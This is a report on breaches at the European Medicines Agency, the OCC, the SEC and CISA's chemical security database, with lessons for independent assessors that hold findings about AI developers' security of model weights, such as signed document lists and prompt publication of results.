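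Two days later, another email relayed a report from an unnamed source in the United States that the latest batches were back at around 70 to 75%, which left the email's writer "cautiously optimistic". EMA authorized the vaccine on December 21.

Together, the two emails show a regulator finding a problem and pressing the manufacturer about it. The first alone, under a misleading title, could suggest that EMA had approved a vaccine it knew to be defective. The leakers did not withhold the second email from everyone, since The BMJ had it. But few people would read the whole collection, about 20 documents and 900 pages according to the Dutch analyst's note, and a screenshot of the worst paragraph would reach far more.

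The leak also raised a fair question about the vaccine's quality, which EMA did not answer very well. It pointed readers to its public assessment report, where it had called the quality "sufficiently consistent and acceptable" in the emergency, but the report did not make clear how Pfizer had resolved the objections. The BMJ asked EMA and its American, British and Canadian counterparts what share of intact mRNA they required. All four declined to say, either citing confidentiality or referring the journal elsewhere. EMA said that there was too little broken mRNA to be a safety risk and that further information from the manufacturer had settled the matter, but it did not comment on effectiveness. Health Canada was more helpful, explaining that Pfizer had investigated the cause and changed its processes, which brought the commercial batches into line with those from the trials.

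EMA also expected people to accept its claim of manipulation without proof. The Dutch note cites a complaint by the journalism site Follow the Money that the agency's press office had answered questions inconsistently and refused to show proof, citing the police investigation. In Follow the Money's reading, the documents showed that staff had open questions and that the agency felt strong pressure from the European Commission to approve the vaccine quickly. The site said the documents did not show whether any question had gone unanswered or whether the pressure had affected how long the approval took.

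The public hardly seemed to notice the leak at first. The Dutch analyst found that people who already distrusted vaccines had shared the story eagerly and then moved on, while willingness to get vaccinated in the Netherlands was rising. These findings cover only the Netherlands and the first few weeks. The analyst warned that the thieves had published only part of what they took and might release more when EMA approved the next vaccine, because leakers often time releases for effect.

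### Approvals and repairs

The breach did not delay the vaccines. EMA said its timelines were unaffected, and although it had a strong interest in saying so, the dates support the claim. It authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 12 days after disclosing the attack and Moderna's in early January.

The affected companies heard early. CCDCOE says EMA informed Pfizer and BioNTech only after the leak, but this must be wrong, because BioNTech issued its statement in December. Establishing exactly what the intruders had read took far longer. In *Update on cyberattack*, a presentation to industry, Nolte (2021) described how EMA, the Dutch police, the EU's computer emergency team and a hired security firm had checked the logs of unlawful access. Staff then went through each document for trade secrets and personal data. EMA held its closing meeting with the companies on May 7, five months after it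 detected the breach, and said it now had a full overview of every document accessed.

That overview was only possible because EMA's systems had logged who opened what. FireEye's customers never got such a definite answer in public. An assessor of AI developers should keep such logs too, on a machine that an intruder in its document store can't reach. But its clients could not wait five months for the result, so it would have to warn them immediately about everything the intruder could have accessed, and shorten the list later.

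The intruders also reached personal data. EMA's *Minutes of the 111th meeting of the Management Board* (2021) mention that data about staff at EMA and national regulators was compromised. The EU's data protection supervisor considered the risk of anyone identifying patients to be very low. For a security assessor, the exposure of staff data would be the bigger worry, since a spy service could use it to approach people who had worked inside a developer.

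EMA told its board in March that it had strengthened its security operations and would invest heavily in the coming months. By June it was revising its security strategy and planning a three-year program of improvements, according to EMA's *Highlights of Management Board* (2021). In October the board approved an amended budget that included money for cybersecurity. EMA has sensibly said little about the measures, so outsiders can't judge whether they would stop the same attack.

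EMA's weaknesses were probably not unusual. The European Court of Auditors' *Cybersecurity of EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2022) found that EU bodies were, overall, not prepared for the threats they faced. Of the 65 bodies surveyed, 60% had no independent head of information security. Among decentralized agencies, which include EMA, only 45% had a security strategy or plan approved by senior management. The auditors did not examine EMA closely, but they cited its breach as an example of what could happen. An AI regulator set up inside a government or the EU may well start with similar weaknesses.

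### A doctored assessment of an AI developer

No one is known to have done to an AI assessor what the intruders did to EMA, but a similar attack is easy to imagine. Suppose that in March a red team reaches a server holding model weights, the developer closes the route, and a retest in May confirms the repair. A thief could then publish the genuine text of the March report under the title "Assessor knew the weights were exposed" and leave out the retest.

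EMA could refer people to a public assessment report that contained much of the science. The developer could publish the retest, but the retest describes its current defenses. If the developer instead denounces one finding as false, readers will assume that the others are true. A spy service could plant a few false findings among real ones to see which the developer denies.

The assessor would also suffer. Emails in which its staff discuss a deadline set by the developer could look like proof that the developer had bought the result, much as the emails about the Commission's pressure did for EMA. Governments and customers might then dismiss the assessor's next warning, even if it was correct. A careless developer could also claim that a genuine leak had been doctored, and outsiders would have no way to check.

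An intruder who can change an assessor's files as well as copy them could mark an open weakness as repaired. If the developer relied on that record, it would cancel the repair and leave the route to the weights open. This would be worse than a public leak, after which everyone at least knows that something has gone wrong. There is no sign that such tampering happened at EMA.

### Signed records and prompt publication

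Digital signatures work well for detecting changes to a text. The assessor's software computes a hash of the report, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even a comma. It then uses a secret key to produce a signature for that hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits exactly that file. If the developer gets a signed copy on the day the report is finished, a later change in the assessor's records will show up when the two compare copies. The secret key has to stay on a separate device, off the network, or an intruder could use it to sign his own version.

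Signing individual documents would have helped EMA little, though. The leakers changed only the selection and the titles. The emails themselves were authentic, so valid signatures would have strengthened the leakers' case.

To show that a leak leaves out a document, the assessor has to sign the file as a whole. The assessor can compute a hash for every document in an assessment, list the hashes in order and sign the list. The list reveals the number of documents but not their contents. If a leak contains the March report, the assessor can point to the later entry for the retest and prove that it existed all along. The assessor should add a long random number to each document before hashing it. Otherwise an attacker could guess a short finding such as "backup server not monitored", compute its hash and check whether it is on the list.

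The assessor also needs to give a copy of the list to someone else before any leak, because a list produced afterwards can't be used to prove when the documents were written. The assessor should store the signatures separately from the reports, so that a thief who copies a report doesn't also get proof that it is real.

A signed list still can't show that a leaked selection is misleading, so somebody has to read the omitted documents. A regulator or a second assessor could read the originals in confidence and state publicly whether the leak misrepresents them. Health Canada did something like this for EMA, perhaps unintentionally, when it explained how the mRNA problem had ended. A reviewer chosen in advance would be more convincing than one the accused assessor picks during a scandal.

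Prompt publication helps most when it comes before the leak. After finishing an assessment, the assessor could publish its date, scope and overall result, and perhaps the number of serious findings still open. A doctored version with 30 serious findings would then look suspicious if the public record listed four. An attacker would learn a little from the number, but far less than from the findings themselves. Once the developer has repaired a flaw and checked that the same mistake does not exist elsewhere, the assessor can usually publish the original finding too. The assessor can publish hardly anything about risks that the developer has decided to accept, so a forger would have the most freedom there.

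## Intrusions at US financial regulators, 2016 to 2025

Bank regulators' examiners routinely check banks' computer security and write down its weaknesses. Their records are much closer to an AI assessor's findings than the vaccine documents stolen from EMA, which revealed little about how Pfizer or Moderna guarded their networks. Intruders could read email at one of these regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), for most of 2023 and all of 2024. When some of the largest American banks learned how much the intruders could have seen, they stopped sending files to the OCC electronically.

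### What the OCC knows about banks

The OCC, a bureau of the US Treasury, supervises national banks, federal savings associations and some American branches of foreign banks. The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) puts the total at 1,010 in September 2025. The banks among them held $16.7 trillion in assets, about two-thirds of the total for all US banks. Roughly 2,000 examiners fully examine each bank every 12 to 18 months, each time assessing its IT and cybersecurity. When they find a serious weakness, they usually send the bank's board a "matter requiring attention", which obliges the bank to fix it, and later check whether it has.

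An examiner's files on a bank can therefore include network diagrams, test results, a list of weaknesses and the progress of repairs, which is much of what a red team would know about an AI developer. This is all supervisory information, the confidential material that a regulator collects or writes while examining a company. Banks sent some of it through the OCC's BankNet portal or its Large File Transfer system, but they also used ordinary email because it was quicker.

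### The hijacked service account

On February 11, 2025, a Microsoft team that hunts for intruders warned the OCC about unusual activity between a service account and staff mailboxes. A service account belongs to a program, such as one that archives mail, and employees don't normally log in with it. Whoever controlled this one had administrator rights and could open other people's mailboxes. In a letter to bank chief executives on April 14, the OCC (2025) said the logins had come through a commercial VPN, which hides a user's location.

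Service accounts suit intruders well because programs use them rather than people. FireEye caught its attackers by checking whether an employee had really registered a new phone, and EMA noticed an employee logging in at strange hours. But a program may run at any hour, and there is no user to ask whether a login was genuine. A program also can't enter a code from a phone, so two-factor authentication often doesn't cover service accounts.

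The OCC confirmed the intrusion the next day, disabled the account and reported the breach to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. It reset every credential in its Microsoft environment and hired Mandiant, the investigations firm that used to be part of FireEye, and later CrowdStrike. The two firms found no sign that the intruders had moved to other OCC systems, and Mandiant confirmed that the hijacked account existed only in the cloud.

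The OCC has not said publicly how the intruders got control of the account. When the OCC (2025) notified Congress on April 8, its acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". He also promised accountability for "any missed internal findings", which suggests that someone at the agency had reported a relevant weakness before the breach and nobody had acted on it. A contractor managed the email system, and the OCC told the banks that it now supervised that work more closely.

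### How long the intruders stayed

The OCC's notices and its letter to the banks left out the number of emails and the date of the first intrusion. The best source for both is a draft of the OCC's letter to Congress, which Bloomberg News saw. Murphy and Bleiberg (2025), in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year*, reported that the intruders had access to about 103 accounts and roughly 150,000 emails from May 2023 until the OCC removed them.

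Other reports give different dates. The Record's *US banking regulator reports on ‘major’ cyber incident involving senior officials’ emails* gives June 2023 but credits Bloomberg, so it is not independent evidence. Information Security Buzz (2025) wrote that the access began in "May or June last year", meaning 2024. This is almost certainly a mistake. It also relied on Bloomberg, whose reporters wrote that the spying had lasted more than a year, and a May 2024 start would make it only nine months. May 2023 is the best date available, which means the intruders had access for about 21 months. The OCC had email logs going back to 2022, so it was in a good position to determine when the access began.

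The number of emails comes to only about 1,450 per account, or three per working day, and a senior official surely gets more than that. The intruders may have had access to some accounts for only part of the time, or the figure may count only the messages they opened. The OCC told the banks that it had identified the messages and attachments the intruders accessed, which fits the second explanation.

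No one appears to have publicly attributed the breach to a particular country or group. The intruders' long stay and choice of mailboxes, which included those of senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors, suggest espionage. But the motive could also have been financial, since people who trade a bank's shares could profit from unpublished information about its health.

China was the obvious suspect because of another break-in at the Treasury. In December 2024 the department disclosed that Chinese state hackers had entered its network through an outside supplier and reached some unclassified documents and the computer of Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary. The Stack's *Department of Treasury declares major incident over OCC breach* identifies the entry point as remote support software from BeyondTrust, whose product a Chinese group exploited again in 2026. BeyondTrust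 said 17 customers were affected. People familiar with the OCC breach could not tell Bloomberg whether the two were connected. If the draft letter is right about May 2023, the intruders were reading OCC email about a year and a half before the Treasury announced its breach, so they probably did not get in through the BeyondTrust software.

### What the emails contained

The OCC has confirmed that the intruders accessed supervisory information provided by banks and some of the OCC's own non-public information. It told Congress that the emails included "highly sensitive information relating to the financial condition" of institutions it supervises. In April 2025 it was still investigating whether the emails also contained data about banks' customers.

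For an AI assessor, the most important question is whether the emails also described weaknesses in the banks' defenses. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg et al., 2025) reported that banks regularly give the OCC vulnerability assessments and reports on their cybersecurity protections. The OCC had not told the banks whether the hacked emails included any such documents, although people often repeat the article's description as if the thieves had taken them.

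The emails that the intruders read probably included some results of the OCC's cybersecurity assessments. The OCC assesses every bank at least once every 18 months, so it would have completed a full round while the intruders had access to its email. Senior officials would have heard about the worst results, probably by email. But banks could send large files, such as full technical reports, through BankNet or the transfer system, and the investigators found no sign that the intruders had reached other OCC systems. The intruders are therefore more likely to have learned which banks had serious problems, and roughly what the problems were, than to have obtained a complete red-team report.

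Robertson and colleagues also mention National Security Letters, secret demands for records that banks receive from government agencies and that can name the targets of counterespionage investigations. The letters would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service even if it never attacked a bank, because they could show which of its people the American government was watching. An AI assessor could receive similar material if a developer shared a government warning about a suspected spy on the developer's staff.

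While its staff were still reviewing the emails, the OCC offered banks a list of the email domains that appeared in them, a useful step that an assessor could copy. A bank that found its domain on the list could search its sent mail for that period and see what it had exposed, without waiting for the OCC to finish. This doesn't help with emails that examiners wrote to each other about the bank, because the bank never had copies of them. An assessor's findings would mostly be in internal emails of that kind.

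### What the banks were told, and when

In its first public notice, on February 26, the OCC (2025) described "a limited number of affected email accounts" and reported no indication of any impact on the financial sector. The agency had analyzed the email logs, which show only which messages were opened, but had not yet read most of the messages themselves. Six weeks later it told Congress that the intrusion was a major incident.

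Some banks learned how serious the breach was only from press reports in April. The OCC wrote to their chief executives 61 days after it confirmed the intrusion. Many bankers noticed the difference between this and the 36 hours a bank has to notify its regulator of a serious computer-security incident, under a rule the OCC helped write. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 36 hours begin when the bank determines that the incident is serious enough to report, and the OCC made its own determination on April 7, one week before it sent the letter. But an agency can delay its warning by delaying that determination, and the banks could have used those two months to change passwords and bring repairs forward.

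### Banks stop sending files

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically, according to Robertson and colleagues. Sagalow (2025), writing for S&P Global, reports that Bank of America also paused some electronic sharing. The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns* reports that Bank of America was sending information through channels it considered more secure. Both reports can be true, since a bank that stops using one channel still has to use another. Citigroup reportedly changed nothing, and the positions of Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were unclear. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and the banks mostly declined to comment.

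The OCC pointed out that its examiners working on site at large banks still had access to whatever they needed. Supervision therefore did not stop, but an examiner who can only read a document at the bank can't easily send it to a specialist elsewhere, compare it with what other banks have submitted, or keep it as evidence in case the bank later disputes the contents.

David Weber, a former enforcement lawyer at the OCC, told Bloomberg that he sympathized with the banks but saw "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". Carleton Goss, another former OCC lawyer, disagreed. He told Sagalow that the banks' position wasn't crazy, because they also have legal and contractual duties to keep other people's information confidential.

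Both are probably right. The banks had good reason to stop emailing confidential information to an agency that had failed to notice an intruder for 21 months. The OCC also expects banks to control the risks from their suppliers, and cutting off a supplier that has just had a breach is a normal precaution. But the OCC is their supervisor, and a bank benefits when its supervisor knows less about it. Outsiders can't tell how much of a pause is due to caution rather than convenience.

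Citigroup was under tighter oversight than its peers because of a consent order, a formal agreement with the OCC to correct past failings. It had as much reason as JPMorgan to pause over the safety of its data, but it apparently felt less free to refuse. This is only one case, and the banks' reasoning is private, but it suggests that the banks in the best standing with a regulator are the ones that can withhold information from it.

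The pattern might be worse with AI developers. A bank can't operate without a supervisor, so the OCC could expect banks to resume sending files eventually. A developer that has hired an assessor voluntarily can end the arrangement, and a breach at the assessor would give it a respectable reason. The developers with the most embarrassing weaknesses would have the strongest motive to do so. A hostile state could even benefit from a clumsy intrusion that everybody notices, if it caused the assessor to lose access for a year.

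### The trade associations' letter

On June 9, 2025, four trade associations wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about security at all the financial regulators. The signatories were the American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute, the Managed Funds Association and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, which published the letter (SIFMA, 2025). The letter puts the number of exposed emails at about 148,000 and gives the same rough starting date, May 2023, but cites Bloomberg for both. It also presents the OCC breach as an example of attacks by nation states but offers no evidence of who was responsible.

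After the SolarWinds campaign, an industry council formed a data protection working group with the Treasury and the regulators. In 2022 the group published recommendations for guarding banks' data and telling banks about breaches, including that an agency should notify affected companies within 72 hours. The intruders got into the OCC's email in 2023. In their letter, the associations argued that the regulators had not carried out the recommendations, citing the OCC breach and an inspector general's report on another agency.

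They asked regulators to hold themselves to the same security standards that they impose on banks, and to warn banks promptly about breaches. They also asked regulators to let banks keep their most sensitive data on their own systems and have examiners read it there. Finally, they asked the agencies to combine their examinations, so that banks don't have to give the same information to several of them.

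The last request was partly about the burden on banks, which have long wanted fewer examinations, but the associations also gave numbers to show that it matters for security. Their members received an average of 100 requests for information before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it. A quarter of the later requests duplicated those from other agencies, and each duplicate leaves a second regulator with a copy of the same confidential information. The numbers come from the banks' own staff, so they may be too high.

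One complaint in the letter was that some examiners still expected banks to submit sensitive data through the usual channels while OCC headquarters was dealing with the breach and many banks had disconnected from its systems. Headquarters had apparently not told the examiners what to do. Any organization with field staff should worry about this, but a small assessor could easily avoid it by deciding beforehand who tells staff to stop collecting files and how clients can send anything urgent.

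The associations went too far, though, in asking regulators to suspend their requests for information whenever a breach occurs. Pausing the compromised channel makes sense, but suspending all requests would let a troubled bank stop answering its supervisor after a breach of the supervisor's email.

### The regulators' answer

The banking regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC) replied on July 16, 2026, 13 months after the letter, with a joint *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026). They recognized some material as "highly sensitive", giving as examples network diagrams, detailed results of penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in), technical details of specific weaknesses, and plans for replacing senior managers. The bank identifies the documents it thinks qualify. If the examiners agree, they can read them on the bank's premises or systems,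 or accept a redacted version or a summary. They can still take a copy for their records if they need one and their superiors approve.

The three agencies also promised to tell banks about a material breach of supervisory information within 72 hours. The Federal Reserve's press release, *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), describes this as 72 hours after discovery, but under the statement itself the 72 hours begin only once the agency has reasonable grounds to believe that a compromise has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. In mid-April 2025, two months after discovering its breach, the OCC was still working out which banks to alert, so its 72 hours would not have started under the statement's wording.

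| What the associations asked for in June 2025 | What they had by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The same security standards for regulators as for banks | Nothing in the joint statement. The OCC has separately begun to align its own controls with the program it uses to examine banks |
| Banks keep their most sensitive data | Largely granted, but examiners decide what qualifies and can still take copies |
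| Prompt warning of breaches | A promise of 72 hours, counted from when the agency knows which banks are affected |
| Combined examinations | Nothing in the joint statement |

The banks' lobbyists were fairly pleased with the agencies' new approach. In the Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Statement on Interagency Supervisory Data Collection Guidance*, Heather Hogsett welcomed it as a way to reduce avoidable risk without weakening supervision. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) quotes similar praise from the American Bankers Association. Pape (2026) was less impressed in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, and contrasted the banks' binding 36-hour rule with the regulators' promise in "a memo nobody can enforce". The agencies did write in their own statement that it creates no enforceable rights.

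The same month, the securities industry group SIFMA published *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), asking regulators to accept oral briefings about security wherever possible. It also argued that banks should not share their most sensitive technical data outside the company at all, including red-team results, detailed network diagrams and data center locations.

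If this means only that the documents should stay in the building, it is close to what the regulators had just agreed to. If it means that examiners should not see red-team results, it would remove one of the few records of how a bank's defenses performed under attack. An examiner who only hears a briefing has to trust the person giving it. Oral briefings can also leave written records, and SIFMA acknowledges that meeting notes and follow-up emails need the same protection as documents. If an examiner hears about an unmonitored server and then emails a colleague about it, the finding is now in the email system, where the OCC's intruders were looking.

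### What inspectors general found

Each of these agencies has an inspector general, an independent official who audits it. Some recent inspector general reports show that other regulators besides the OCC also had weak control over supervisory information.

The report that the trade associations cited concerned the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which had suffered a breach in 2023. The bureau's inspector general found in May 2025 that it did not properly limit access to supervisory information and had no defined process for telling companies when it had lost their information. American Banker's *CFPB's cybersecurity program 'no longer effective'* (2025) reports that the bureau's security rating then fell from level 4 to level 2, out of 5, within one fiscal year. The bureau had cut off contractors who maintained its systems, and many employees had left, including the chief risk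 officer. If a nonprofit assessor lost a large donor, its security could decline in the same way within a few months, while its servers still held findings from earlier assessments.

Federal Reserve examiners of the largest banks record their work in a system called OASIS. CIGFO's *Annual Report of the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight* (2026) summarizes a review in which the Fed's inspector general found that users could see more sensitive information than their assignments seemed to justify. The reviewers were still planning an evaluation, but the problems were clear enough that they told the Fed to fix them before the evaluation continued. Excess access doesn't let an intruder in, but it increases how much an intruder can see with one stolen account. If an examiner of one bank can open the files on ten others, someone who steals that examiner's password can open them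 too.

The same inspector general issued two more reports later in 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Fed officials mishandled sensitive information*, covered a finding that the Fed had failed to keep critical economic information away from "foreign adversaries". It came out on July 16, the day the Fed and the other agencies announced that they would handle banks' confidential information more carefully. In September, Volkova (2026), in *Fed watchdog flags gaps in security incident oversight*, reported weaknesses in how information security incidents are identified and resolved.

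The Treasury's inspector general gave the OCC's security program a good rating, level 4, for fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024, when the intruders were still in the agency's email. An audit like this looks at the whole program, which can be sound in general and still have one badly guarded account. An AI developer therefore needs more than a rating to know whether an assessor can keep a secret.

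The OCC also reports that in April 2025 a security firm confirmed it had found no advanced intruders in the agency's "on-premise" network, meaning the computers in its own buildings. This may be accurate, but the hijacked account was in the cloud, and the assurance covers only the on-premise network, where nobody had found a problem.

In February 2026, an outside researcher discovered a flaw affecting both BankNet and the OCC's file transfer system, along with several related systems. Mandiant and CrowdStrike had been asked to examine BankNet and the transfer system after the email breach. They may have missed the flaw, or a later change may have introduced it. In its first notice about the flaw, the OCC (2026) said that the researcher had acted under its disclosure policy, which since 2021 has allowed outsiders to look for and report flaws in certain systems. The agency fixed the flaw the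 next day and took the systems offline.

Staff then checked months of activity logs over a weekend. The OCC (2026) later announced that only the researcher had got in during the period it examined, and that no data had been taken. The agency had told the public within days this time. The outcome also depended on luck, because an honest person found the flaw, which was in the systems that banks use to send their supervisory information.

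### The SEC intrusion of 2016

The intruders at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, wanted money. Listed companies file their results through the SEC's EDGAR system, which then publishes them. Anyone who read the results before publication could trade the shares before the price moved.

The hackers got in through an EDGAR feature that lets a company submit a test version of its results to check the format before filing them. Fortune's *Here’s the Latest About What the SEC Hackers Stole* (2017), a Reuters story, explains that companies are supposed to use made-up figures in these tests. A few used their real figures, often just before the real filing, and the SEC had not protected the test filings properly.

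The SEC's technology staff detected the intrusion in October 2016, saw no evidence that anybody had taken data, and dealt with it themselves. Officials understood what had happened only when the SEC's enforcement lawyers noticed suspicious trading ahead of company announcements and asked whether some companies had been testing with real figures. Jay Clayton, who became chairman in May 2017, heard about the intrusion that August.

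The SEC publicly disclosed the intrusion on September 20, 2017, about eleven months after detecting it. The delay was awkward because the SEC investigates companies for disclosing their own breaches too slowly. Fortune's *SEC Hack Possibly Used for Insider Trading Rattles Wall Street* (2017), also from Reuters, quotes former SEC official John Reed Stark on the irony that the SEC might have been "the unwitting tipper in an insider trading scheme".

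Government auditors had been warning the SEC about its security for years. *Information Security* (2017), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, listed 26 recommendations that the SEC had not carried out by the end of September 2016. The SEC detected the intrusion the following month. Eleven of the recommendations were left over from earlier audits and covered basic protections such as guarding the edges of the network, checking users' identities and encrypting sensitive information in transit. The SEC had carried out 47 others during the year. GAO looked mainly at the systems behind the SEC's own financial accounts, and there is no sign that it had warned about EDGAR's test filings in particular.

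In January 2019, the SEC and federal prosecutors in New Jersey brought charges. The SEC accused a Ukrainian hacker, six traders and two companies of using the stolen figures to trade ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016, for a profit of at least $4.1 million. The hacker already faced charges over an earlier scheme to steal press releases before publication, and the FBI had been considering a link between the two schemes in 2017.

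The SEC thieves exposed themselves by trading on what they had stolen, because trades leave records and the SEC is unusually good at finding suspicious ones. Whoever read the OCC's email left no such records, and Microsoft noticed the intrusion only from the account's behavior. The harm at the SEC was also limited because each stolen figure became worthless when the company published its results, usually within days. Information about weaknesses at a bank or an AI developer stays useful to an intruder until someone fixes them.

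The SEC didn't need the real figures in those test filings and could have rejected or deleted them. An AI assessor will also receive things it didn't ask for, such as a working password in a log file or a list of employees attached to a network diagram. Its staff should delete these on arrival and tell the developer to change the password.

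## The intrusion into the US chemical security database, 2024

From 2007 to 2023, the owners of America's most dangerous chemical plants had to describe their security, including its weak points, to the federal government through one online system. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ran the system, and in January 2024 an intruder broke into the device guarding it. The breach is the closest known precedent for what might happen if a government collected AI developers' accounts of how they protect their weights. CISA had gathered the plants' weaknesses in one place, on standard forms, whereas the OCC's intruders had to search ordinary emails for banks' weaknesses.

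### What the plants had to submit

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) program was meant to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them on site. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that about 45,000 American facilities made, used or stored hazardous chemicals in 2023, and that CISA had classified about 3,200 of them as high-risk. The high-risk facilities had to meet 18 security standards, and inspectors were supposed to visit them every two years. Facilities submitted their paperwork through a portal described in CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT)*.

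CISA (2024) listed the contents of CSAT in a letter to the plants after the breach. The last column of the table is an analogy.

| Record in CSAT | What it contained | Nearest equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Top-Screen survey | The dangerous chemicals at a site, how the site stored them, and its layout | Where the weights are and on what hardware |
| Security Vulnerability Assessment | The site's critical assets and its own analysis of its weak points | The register of known risks |
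| Site Security Plan | Security measures in place and planned | The security plan, with repair dates |
| Personnel vetting records | Names and birth dates of people with access to restricted areas | The list of people who can copy the weights |

Unlike most companies that file with a regulator, each high-risk site also had to describe where its defenses fell short. Companies have reasons to understate their failings to a regulator, so these assessments were probably less frank than a red team's notes. The plans could still reveal weaknesses. If a plant promised to install cameras along its north fence the next year, an attacker who read the plan would learn that it had none there yet.

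CISA's inspectors also found problems, including alarm systems that nobody monitored. CISA did not list inspection reports among the records at risk, so the intruder probably did not see the inspectors' findings.

### Four days in January

The intruder got in through an Ivanti Connect Secure appliance, a device that lets users connect to a network from outside it. Such a device must be reachable from the internet, so anyone online can try to exploit a flaw in it.

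CISA's director, Jen Easterly, later told Senator Chuck Grassley that the agency had been following reports of flaws in Ivanti's devices since early January, and on January 19 had ordered federal agencies to protect theirs. Grassley (2025) published her letter along with a notice that DHS had sent to Congress in April 2024. Easterly wrote that CISA had rapidly complied with its own order, including on the systems that the intruder reached. But the intrusion began on January 23, according to CISA's later account. CISA has not said whether its protective steps came too late or didn't work. DHS called the flaws zero-days, but CISA was already warning others about them, so DHS presumably meant that Ivanti had not yet fixed them.

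The intruder installed a webshell on the device and used it several times over two days. A webshell is a small program that carries out commands sent to it over the web. CISA called this one advanced and said that its type can run malicious commands or write files to the underlying system.

CISA's public notice, reproduced in WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Notification of Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Cybersecurity Intrusion* (2024), dates the discovery of the intrusion to January 26 and gives the impression that CISA made it alone. But according to Easterly's letter to Grassley, a security researcher and one of CISA's vendors had alerted the agency on January 25 and 26. The OCC also learned of its intruders from an outsider, Microsoft. An assessor should therefore make it easy for outsiders to report a problem and have staff on duty who will take their reports seriously.

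After discovering the intrusion, CISA quickly took CSAT offline, cut it off from the rest of the network and began an investigation with its own threat hunters and DHS's network operations center. The intruder had access for a few days at most, compared with about 21 months at the OCC.

The tips also concerned a second system, CISA Gateway. CISA had used it to show federal, state and local officials certain data from the chemical program on a map, so the two systems compromised that week may have held some of the same information. CISA has published far less about the Gateway. Easterly wrote only that the agency had seen no sign of anyone inappropriately accessing or copying records in either system.

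Nobody has publicly named the intruder. DHS told Congress that the tactics were consistent with what CISA had written about state-backed attacks on Ivanti devices. The Washington Times (2024) adds that the security firm Mandiant had linked the exploitation of flaws in the devices that January to a Chinese espionage group. However, other attackers could have used the same flaws.

### How CISA's claims fit together

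In its June 2024 letter to the plants, CISA said it had found no evidence that anyone had copied data out of CSAT, and no sign of the intruder beyond the Ivanti device. It said all the information was encrypted and the intruder's type of access did not expose the keys. But it warned of "potential unauthorized access" to the surveys, vulnerability assessments, security plans, vetting records and user accounts.

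These claims can all be true, because the first two describe what the investigators found and the warning describes what they might have missed. How much they could have missed depends on how much the system recorded. DHS had told Congress in April that visibility into the "antiquated" CSAT was limited, so CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence".

As a hypothetical example, if investigators initially put the chance of a theft at 50%, finding no evidence of one should lower their estimate to about 9% if CSAT's logs would have revealed 90% of thefts, but only to about 44% if the logs would have revealed 20%. CISA has not published anything that would let outsiders judge which case is closer to the truth.

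In a webinar that July, someone asked whether the intruder could have taken screenshots of the data. Kelly Murray, who ran CISA's chemical security work, said the agency had evidence only that someone had placed the webshell and pinged it (checked that it responded). "We hope that our security measures worked," she said, according to The Washington Times.

The intruder probably did not get the security plans. A few brief contacts with a webshell would fit an attacker who was planting footholds on many Ivanti devices and planned to return to the interesting ones. CISA was still right to warn the plants, because it could not rule out that the plans had been taken.

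But CISA should have told the plants about the poor logging, which it left out of both its letter to them and its separate letter to people whose details were in the system (CISA, 2024). Both letters say that the investigation had ended without finding a theft. A plant manager could reasonably have been more reassured by that than the evidence justified. CISA may have learned more between April and June, but no investigation can recover events that a system never recorded. An assessor that reports "no evidence of theft" to its clients should say in the same paragraph what its logs would have shown if there had been one.

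### What encryption at rest protects

CISA used AES 256, a standard encryption method that scrambles and unscrambles data with the same key. The number of possible keys has 78 digits, so nobody can try them all. Encryption "at rest" means the data is scrambled while in storage, so someone who steals a disk, copies the database files or finds an old backup cannot read it without the key.

But the software has to decrypt a record whenever an authorized user opens it. An intruder who appears to be that user can read the record without needing the key.

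One way to do this is to hijack a session. When a user logs in, the server gives the browser a token, a long random string, so that the user doesn't have to re-enter a password for every page. The server treats whoever presents the token as the user. A remote-access device is a promising place to steal tokens and passwords because users' connections pass through it. This is why the question about screenshots was a good one, since a screenshot of a decrypted security plan is as useful to an attacker as the file.

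CISA found no evidence of stolen credentials, but it advised account holders to change any password they had also used for CSAT. A stolen account would have given limited access. DHS's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Personnel Surety Program* (2015), a privacy assessment of the vetting part of CSAT, explains that people who entered names could see only the records they had submitted. A more senior user, called an Authorizer, could see the records of everyone they supervised. An intruder with one plant's account would therefore have seen only that company's vetting records.

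No plant employees should have been logged in by January 2024. According to SAFTENG's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) program EXPIRES*, a notice on a trade website, users lost access to the portal when the program's legal authority lapsed in July 2023. CISA's staff and administrators could presumably still log in, and one of their sessions would have revealed far more than a plant employee's.

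### Keeping the keys somewhere else

DHS also told Congress that CISA had "discovered" copies of the encryption keys stored within the CSAT environment, which suggests that their presence was unexpected. CISA reported that the system's architecture would have made the keys invisible to the intruder, which may well be true of an intruder confined to the Ivanti device. But encryption at rest is supposed to protect data when an intruder gets past the outer device and reaches the storage, and it helps much less if the keys are nearby.

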